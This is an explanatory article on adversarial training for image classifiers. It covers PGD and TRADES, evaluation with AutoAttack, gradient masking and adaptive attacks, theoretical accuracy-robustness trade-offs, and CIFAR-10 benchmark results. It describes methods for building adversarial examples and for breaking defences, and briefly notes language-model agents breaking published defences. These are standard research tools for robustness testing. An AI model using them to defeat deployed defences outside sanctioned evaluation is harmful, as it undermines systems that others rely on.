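# Clean accuracy and robust accuracy in adversarial training, and why the gains can be small on structured vision tasks

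## How adversarial training works and how its results are measured

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies them. It is among the most effective known defences against such inputs. The method raises accuracy under attack but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. How good this trade-off looks depends on the task and on how thoroughly the testers attacked the model.

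The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, correctly labelled the original "panda". The researchers then shifted the pixel values by ε = 0.007 on the network's own scale, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon", although the two pictures look the same to a person.

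To choose the shifts, the researchers computed whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the model's loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, and moved the value in whichever direction raised it. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with simple arithmetic. If a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with an average weight of 0.01, a shift of 0.007 in each value changes the sum by more than 10. Random noise of the same size changes the sum very little, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel.

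### What the attacker may change and may know

A claim of robustness must specify how much an attacker may change an image, because enough alteration can turn any image into any other. This limit is the perturbation budget ε, measured in a stated norm of δ, the list of changes to all the pixel values. The L∞ norm of δ is its largest absolute change, so the L∞ ball of radius ε around an image contains every image in which no pixel value has changed by more than ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the L2 ball limits the overall size of the alteration but lets the attacker concentrate it in a few pixel values.

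The usual L∞ budget on small images is 8/255. An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Under this budget, an attacker can change every value in the picture at once by up to 8 levels in either direction, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the L2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes. That 0.5 is measured with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the original 0 to 255 scale, an attacker can move all 3,072 values in a picture by about 2.3 levels each, or a single value by 127.

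Both balls are poor models of a real attacker. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount and has no reason to stay within either limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this but defend the balls because they are precise enough to test against, and because a model that fails inside them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. But a model that is robust inside a ball may still fail against those attacks.

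An attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them and must either query the model and observe its outputs or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they transfer. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) points out that a black-box attacker may still know which defence is in use and lack only its exact parameters. A model that truly withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, and researchers mostly test in the white-box setting, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything but the key is public.

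### Training on the worst nearby image

Standard training adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the average loss L(θ, x, y) over images x with correct labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss anywhere in the ball around it:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

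The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. If the worst loss in the ball is small, no permitted change fools the model, so the training goal covers every attack within the budget, including ones nobody has invented yet. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

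For CIFAR-10, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses an attack budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and ten attack steps. Suppose PGD training with these settings is applied to an image that has a red value of 100 at some pixel. The program first moves the image to a random point within the budget, so the red value could start anywhere from 92 to 108, say at 105. It then runs the altered image through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Using only the sign of each gradient entry, it moves every value two levels in the direction that raises the loss. If more red raises the loss, 105 becomes 107. The L∞ limit applies to each value separately, so the loss rises most steeply when every value moves by the same full step.

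Projection comes next. Another step up would bring the red value to 109, outside the permitted range of 92 to 108, and the program sets it back to 108. It also keeps every value between 0 and 255. In symbols, with x′ for the altered image, α for the step size and Π for the projection, each attack step is:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x′, y)) )

For an L2 budget, the program scales the gradient to unit length instead of taking the sign of each entry as the L∞ version does. If a step makes the change δ longer than ε, the projection scales all of δ back down to length ε.

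After ten such rounds, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered image and its original correct label, and updates the weights as in standard training. It must generate new attacks for the next batch because the network has changed.

By Danskin's theorem, an update at one attacked image reduces the worst-case loss over the whole ball if the loss function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues offer experimental evidence instead. The loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, and when they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly. One run of PGD therefore usually finds a point about as bad as further runs would. A different kind of attack could still find a worse one, which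 turned out to matter a great deal for measuring robustness.

Adversarial training is much slower than standard training, which needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch. Ten attack steps add ten more of each, for a total of eleven pairs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the slowdown at typically more than tenfold. The network often has to be bigger as well. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image, although the same networks learned ordinary classification without trouble.

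Adversarial training takes less computation if it uses a single large attack step, the fast gradient sign method that produced the panda example. But this can cause what *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes as catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, accuracy against PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy against the one-step attack climbs, sometimes above accuracy on clean images. *SORA* attributes this to the fixed step length, which keeps producing the same kind of point, so the network learns to classify those points correctly but not the ones between them and the clean image. In one collapsed model, accuracy against the one-step attack was high at 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255, even though the smaller change should be easier to withstand. Testing that model only with the attack used in training would have missed the failure. *SORA* addresses the problem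 by varying the step length during training.

### TRADES and its weight β

The min-max objective contains only attacked images. It has no term for accuracy on clean ones, and so no setting with which a developer could choose between the two. Zhang and colleagues supplied one. They start from an identity: a model's error under attack equals its ordinary error plus its boundary error, meaning the share of images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. For a model f, and with D as a measure of how far two sets of predicted probabilities differ, the loss on one image is:

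L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x′))

The term L(f(x), y) is the standard loss on the clean image. The term with β penalises any disagreement between the prediction on the clean image and the prediction on the worst nearby one. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ where later papers write β.) This penalty doesn't depend on the correct label, so it applies even when the clean prediction is wrong, and the attack inside TRADES maximises disagreement rather than error. At the clean image itself, the disagreement and its gradient are both zero, which would leave the attack with no direction to move in, so TRADES starts it from a tiny random displacement.

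Setting β to zero gives standard training. With a very large β, the model that minimizes the loss gives the same output for every image, which makes it perfectly stable but useless. Between these extremes, increasing β trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried ten values from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, and every increase lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy hardly changed, probably because the task is easier. Two TRADES models with different β can therefore differ in both accuracies even if neither uses a better method.

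### Why a robust accuracy depends on the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the budget also permits leaving an image unaltered.

Ideally one would want the share of images on which no permitted change at all causes an error. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy that way, and then explain why nobody can report it for a large model: the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. An attack that succeeds proves that an image is vulnerable. An attack that fails proves nothing, since the image may be safe or the attack may be poor. Every robust accuracy that comes from attacks is therefore an upper bound, and better attacks can only bring it down. (Certification methods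 approach from below with a mathematical guarantee, but the guaranteed figure is often far too low.)

Plain PGD can be a poor attack for numerical reasons. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size, which suits some models and not others, and to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a model assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant causes this without changing any classifications. Croce and Hein showed the reverse on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every gradient entry was zero and PGD achieved little. When they divided the scores by a constant, which left the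 classifications effectively unchanged, the same attack gave a lower and far more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence spoils the gradients that attacks rely on but does not remove the adversarial examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists several causes: operations with no usable derivative, randomness in the network or its input, and long chains of computation through which gradients explode or vanish. Gradient masking can also occur in adversarial training. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature on robustness testing, reports that Li and colleagues found it even in TRADES models under certain combinations of batch size, β and learning rate.

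Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the tester doesn't have to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with a step of 2ε and check progress at set points. If too few recent steps have raised the loss, they halve the step and return to the best image so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn and uses a loss built from ratios of output scores, so multiplying the scores by a constant has no effect. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and uses no gradients. The gradient-based attacks run for 100 iterations each. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

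Croce and Hein retested 49 deterministic models from recent papers with AutoAttack and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Small reductions in testing change the results much less once the attack is strong. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut AutoAttack to 40 steps, dropped FAB and used a quarter of the test images, and its figures were about half a point above the leaderboard's. Part of that gap may come from the choice of images.

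### Unusual defences and adaptive attacks

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and, because AutoAttack works well on ordinary networks, admits only models that resemble them. Croce and colleagues require that a model's gradients are not generally zero, that it always gives the same output for the same input, and that it does not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that break these conditions often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The leaderboard also raises a warning when Square Attack, a black-box attack, brings robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, so if the black-box attack does better, something is probably wrong with the gradients.

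That warning is based on a network proposed by Xiao and colleagues, in which each layer keeps only its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input therefore make the output change abruptly, which makes the gradient useless. They reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, although FAB on its own found no adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one and reduced it to 7.4%, so AutoAttack, a standard test, had still overstated the model's robustness by more than a factor of two.

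Testing defences of this sort requires an adaptive attack, one designed against the whole of a particular defence with knowledge of how it works. The techniques are fairly standard. If a component has no derivative, the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a component is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. It is harder to identify which component the defence depends on and to choose a loss that tracks the attack's success. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although nearly all had been published with some adaptive evaluation. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original evaluations, but no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen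 defences.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences that combined a new idea with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the new component hampers the attack that generates the training images, the model trains on weak examples. This matters for knowledge-based defences, which combine learned models with human-supplied rules, attributes or part labels. These defences have several networks and a reasoning step, so an attack on the main classifier alone would leave most of the defence untested.

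Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but that may change. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of published defences to break, and the more successful model broke 21% of them unaided. Language models have improved much since then, so 21% is better treated as a lower bound.

### Structured vision tasks

Everything so far concerns a classifier that assigns one label to each picture and treats the labels as unrelated names, so "panda" and "gibbon" are just two of its possible outputs. Many practical tasks have more structure, and the term "structured vision task" covers two kinds of them.

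In one kind of structured task, the labels obey known relations between parts or attributes. A stop sign is a red octagon with the word "STOP" on it. A speed-limit sign in most of Europe is a white disc with a red rim and a number. Anyone who knows these facts can check a classifier's answer against them. A prediction of "speed limit" for a red octagon with "STOP" on it must be wrong. To pass the check, an attacker has to make the shape, colour and text all agree with the false label within one perturbation budget. In both standard and adversarial training, the network can learn these relations only from examples, and neither method penalises a prediction for contradicting them.

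In the other kind, the output has many linked parts. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so a street scene becomes a map of road, pavement, cars, pedestrians and sky. A frame of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels needs about two million labels, and they depend on one another, since a car occupies a connected patch and usually stands on a road. The min-max objective still applies if the loss is summed over pixels, but a successful attack is harder to define. An alteration might change the labels of a few hundred pixels along a kerb, or remove a pedestrian from the map and leave 99% of it intact. Robust accuracy scores a whole image only as right or wrong, so segmentation needs measures that count pixels or compare regions, and an attack that does well on one measure can do poorly on another.

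## A simple problem where accuracy and robustness conflict, and whether images are like it

People who call the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy inherent could mean that, for some data distributions, no classifier is both very accurate and robust. They could mean that natural images are such a distribution, or only that current methods lose clean accuracy with the data now available.

A theorem from 2018 proves that accuracy and robustness conflict for some data distributions. Experiments support the claim that they also conflict under current training methods. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared published robust models with ordinary ones and found that the robust models had substantially lower clean accuracy, even when the architecture was the same. Whether the two must conflict on natural images is still in dispute.

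### One strong feature and many weak ones

The theorem comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, who invented a small artificial problem for it. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers called features. The first feature usually equals the label. The others follow normal distributions whose means lean very slightly towards it:

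x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

x₂, …, x₍d+1₎ ~ N(ηy, 1), independently

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that predicts the sign of this average and ignores the first feature therefore has a clean accuracy of about 99.9%.

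An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can reverse this. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from every weak feature. Each mean moves from 0.03 to −0.03, the average moves from three standard deviations above zero to three below, and the classifier is wrong about 99.9% of the time. Each shift is small compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1, but 10,000 shifts in the same direction add up, as they did in the panda picture. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore scores 95% on both clean and attacked examples.

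### Why no classifier escapes the bound

A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature and get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the fraction p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 1%, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit by 19 points.

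Counting examples shows where the bound comes from. Out of 10,000 clean examples, about 500 have a strong feature that points to the wrong class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes. Even if all of them are among these 500, it follows the weak features in at least 400 cases, or 80%. The attacker then reverses the weak features of the 9,500 examples whose strong feature is right. Each becomes statistically identical to a clean example of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, which now gives the wrong answer. It gets at most 1,900 of the 10,000 right. If some of its 100 mistakes are outside the 500, the maximum is lower.

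This argument holds regardless of the number of training examples or the form of the classifier. Even the most accurate classifier possible, built with full knowledge of the distribution, is vulnerable.

The compromise still depends on the training method. For a standard type of linear classifier and slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues proved that standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives an accuracy of p on both. With p = 0.95, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by four or five points and raises robust accuracy by at least 94, which makes it clearly worthwhile on this problem for anyone who expects attacks.

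### The cost of a decision boundary

Geometric work from 2026 extends the conflict beyond this construction. A decision boundary is the surface where a classifier's prediction changes, and any example within ε of it is open to attack. A smaller boundary can therefore improve robust accuracy, even where high clean accuracy requires a larger one.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study this choice for two-class problems and L2 attacks. Suppose examples are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and label A is more likely everywhere except in a strip of width 0.01, where B is correct 70% of the time. A classifier can erase the strip by answering A everywhere, which lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points. If it keeps the strip, an attacker with a budget of 0.02 can change the answer for every example in the strip or within 0.02 of either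 side, which is 5% of all examples. Erasing the strip therefore gives higher robust accuracy.

Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that, for the worst distributions in a broad class, attacks add error that remains even when the classifier's designer knows the distribution exactly. For some attack sizes, a method that learns clean classification as fast as possible cannot also reach the best possible robust error rate. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also proves a trade-off that infinite data does not remove, for a simplified transformer that learns each task from examples in its input. These results all concern specified families of distributions, so they do not establish that photographs are among the unfavourable cases.

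Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) give a more optimistic result in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They compare the boundaries of the most accurate and most robust classifiers, and allow both boundaries any shape. If the classes separate steadily on either side of the accurate boundary, the distance between the two is at most proportional to ε where the accurate boundary is smooth, and to √ε where it has corners. They contrast this with earlier impossibility results, which they attribute to overly simple classifiers. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear ones. A small movement of the boundary can still affect many examples, because nearly all the examples in the artificial problem lie within 0.06 of the averaging classifier's boundary.

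Their guarantee for finite data also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.1, that number is at least about 10¹⁵, ignoring constant factors, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

Geometric measurements of trained networks are less informative about the trade-off. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) found that among ImageNet models on RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional "perceptual manifolds", roughly the sets of inputs that a model assigns to a class. This is a correlation, and it concerns robustness rather than clean accuracy.

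Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, inserted constant-valued pixels into CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy rose from 90.5% to 95.6%, and they report a fall in robustness. But every model used standard training and had almost no robustness to begin with, so accuracy under AutoAttack only went from 0.01% to 0.00%. Resetting the inserted pixels after the attack brought accuracy back to 86%, but the attack did not account for the reset. An adaptive attack would have concentrated on the original pixels.

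### Non-robust features in photographs

If photographs resemble the artificial problem, they should contain patterns that help classification but that an attacker can easily reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for such patterns. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that E[y · f(x)] is positive. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, like the weak features above.

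In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing.

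The small alterations must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify unaltered photographs. Gabriel Goh later found that traces of the visible features had leaked into the new labels, but this leakage explains only a small part of the result. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which leakage would reduce accuracy. They gave every dog the same wrong label, and did likewise for the other classes, so a network that relied on visible features would learn the wrong answers. The network still scored 43.7%.

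Adversarial training discourages a network from using such features and so removes useful information. That supports the mechanism in the artificial problem, but it does not show that the network needs this information. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution where standard training picks up non-robust features even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and adversarial training finds that classifier. An image may contain both a robust and a non-robust cue to the same label, and a network can often do without one of them.

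### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. In four datasets they measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The smallest distances were:

| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual ε |
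|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

All the distances exceed 2ε, though the figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness levels in at least one pixel value, while an attacker may change each value by up to 8.

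Yang and colleagues then prove that separation between classes is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose that every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of another, and that a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from all the others, so the classifier is still right. The theorem does not apply to the artificial problem, whose classes overlap because normal distributions have no outer limit. The attacker's budget in that problem also equals the distance between the class means, whereas the usual budgets for images are much smaller than the measured gaps between classes.

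Yang and colleagues' argument is weakest where it moves from a sample of images to all possible images, as they partly concede. The artificial problem also passes their test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, any two examples will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attack budget is 0.06. This margin is wider than on CIFAR-10, yet the bound rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust. Points scattered in thousands of dimensions are usually far apart whether or not their classes overlap. The measurements therefore show that some classifier could be accurate and robust on these particular images, but not that one could be on new images from the same source.

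Human vision is better evidence. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues point out that researchers choose perturbations too small for people to notice. People are therefore already accurate and robust classifiers, leaving aside any images that an attack changes enough to alter their true label. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this reply, noting that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision suggests that images probably don't force losses of robust accuracy anywhere near as large as the present ones, but robustness may still conflict with the last few points of clean accuracy.

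### How limited data can produce the trade-off

Raghunathan and colleagues show that clean accuracy can fall even when a perfect and robust rule exists, simply because the learner has too few examples. Suppose that the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃ and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 1. Many linear rules fit it, and a learner that prefers small coefficients picks y = x₃. Now add a second correct example, (1, 1, 0) with y = 1, as a stand-in for the altered images of adversarial training. The rule with the smallest coefficients that fits both is

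y = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃

The coefficient of x₁ has moved closer to its true value of 1, but the coefficient of x₂, which was correct at 0, is now wrong. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with mean zero, and have variances of 1 and 9 in the test data, the mean squared error rises from 1 to (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. The extra data was correct but made the rule worse, because the learning method favors small coefficients and so put weight on x₂ as well as x₁. The harm disappears when there are enough examples to determine every coefficient.

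On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between standard and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found almost the reverse: adversarial training helped clean accuracy when training images were few, most clearly on MNIST, and hurt it when they were many. These findings could both be right if the gap changes direction as the training set grows. In a theoretical model by Min and colleagues, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero, provided that the perturbations are small. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, too few to determine how large its gap would eventually be with more data.

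Unlabelled images can partly make up for the shortage. In robust self-training, developers train a standard model, use it to label extra images, and then train a second model adversarially on all the images. For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this method never gives a higher clean error than standard training, and that its robust error equals its clean error. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, adding 500,000 images raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 87.3% to 91.8% and its accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack from 45.8% to 58.5%.

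Standard training reached 95.2% clean accuracy without the extra unlabelled images and 96.4% with them. When standard and adversarial training used the same data, adding these images reduced the gap in clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 4.6. This supports the view that limited data causes part of the loss, but it doesn't explain the rest.

Yang and colleagues found further signs of a data problem. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images, so it had the capacity to fit the attacked images but failed to generalise from them. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES model from 48.6% to 52.3% under a ten-step PGD attack and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With plain adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but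 slightly lowered robust accuracy.

### Whether the training loss asks for too much

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute much of the conflict between accuracy and robustness to the usual definition of robust error. Suppose that a blurred picture has a 90% probability of showing a dog and a slightly altered version has a 60% probability. A model that predicts these probabilities is as accurate as possible. But the usual adversarial loss compares the prediction on the altered picture with the label probabilities of the original, so it penalises the model for predicting 60%. Minimising that loss pushes the model towards predictions that vary too little within each ball.

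Pang and colleagues compare the prediction on the altered picture with the true probabilities for that altered picture. The true probabilities then minimise both the robust error and the clean error. Nobody knows these probabilities for real images, so the researchers derive a bound for use in training. In practice, they replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of disagreement between predicted probabilities, with a squared difference.

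For a small network trained with TRADES, this raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 49%. For a larger network trained with a million generated images, the best earlier method had 86.0% clean and 60.7% robust accuracy, and theirs had 88.6% and 61.0%. Much of that gain came from a lower β. With the squared loss, reducing β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy by two points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

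The bound of Tsipras and colleagues still applies despite the redefinition. Pang and colleagues keep the usual test of robust accuracy because they assume that the most likely label stays the same throughout the ball, even if its probability varies. In the artificial problem, the most likely label does change within the ball, and whether it does so for natural images is disputed. Pang and colleagues also accept that a trade-off remains when training data are limited. Their results are best read as evidence that the usual loss makes the trade-off worse than it needs to be.

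Some of the loss also comes from attacking every training image equally hard, at least in one small network trained on CIFAR-10. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the images that this network classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. When they limited the training perturbation on these images to 0.8/255 or removed it, robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable choice of perturbation raised clean accuracy. The same reduction on the remaining images greatly lowered robust accuracy.

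## CIFAR-10: what adversarial training has achieved

Researchers have tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 more than on any other dataset, usually with an L∞ budget of 8/255. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen) compares standard and adversarial training on ResNet-18, a small and common network. With standard training, the network classifies 94.17% of clean test images correctly and none of the attacked ones. With adversarial training, it classifies 82.45% of clean images and 50.04% of attacked images correctly. On the 10,000 test images, adversarial training therefore gives 1,172 fewer correct answers without an attack and 5,004 more under attack.

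Both figures have since risen considerably. Most of the scores below come from the RobustBench leaderboard. The two for vision transformers come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, and from Huang and colleagues. The name WideResNet-34-10 means that the network has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design.

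| Year | Main change | Network | Generated images | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | PGD training, stopped early | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2020 | Larger network, tuned settings | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
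| 2021 | Generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Better generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Network and data sizes from scaling laws | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer, long training | ViT-L/2 | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| 2026 | Alignment with diffusion features | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |

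Until 2020, the models in this table gained robust accuracy while their clean accuracy stayed near 85%. After that, both rose, mainly because developers found a way to get more training images.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that plain PGD training could match TRADES if they stopped it earlier, so the nine-point gain between 2018 and 2019 may not be due to the TRADES loss.

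Rice and colleagues repeated the original PGD training on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy throughout. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack reached 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when they cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update). By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images was still going down. They call this robust overfitting. It also occurs with TRADES, whose robust accuracy in their reproduction peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Standard training rarely shows this kind of drop, and developers normally train for as long as they can.

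Lowering the learning rate more gradually doesn't prevent the decline. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) reports severe overfitting after epoch 130 even with smooth schedules. Its explanation treats adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a trainer, in which the trainer becomes too strong once the learning rate is small, whatever the schedule. The network then memorises non-robust features of the attacked training images.

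Rice and colleagues tried the usual remedies, including penalties on large weights and two ways of varying the training pictures (masking out a patch, and blending two images). None of these alone did clearly better than early stopping. Only extra unlabelled data sometimes did. The drawbacks of early stopping are that it ends training while the network could still learn something useful, and that it requires a fair way to choose when to stop. Rice and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best test score, which slightly overstates the result. A developer would have to hold back some training images to make that choice.

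### Why generated images raise both accuracies

Extra photographs are not always available, but a diffusion model can generate new images. It is a network trained to remove noise from images, so it can start from pure noise and produce an image that was not in its training set. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used one trained only on CIFAR-10. They generated each image for a chosen class and used that class as the label. For their smaller sets, they generated five million images and kept one million in total, choosing those that a standard classifier scored highest within each class.

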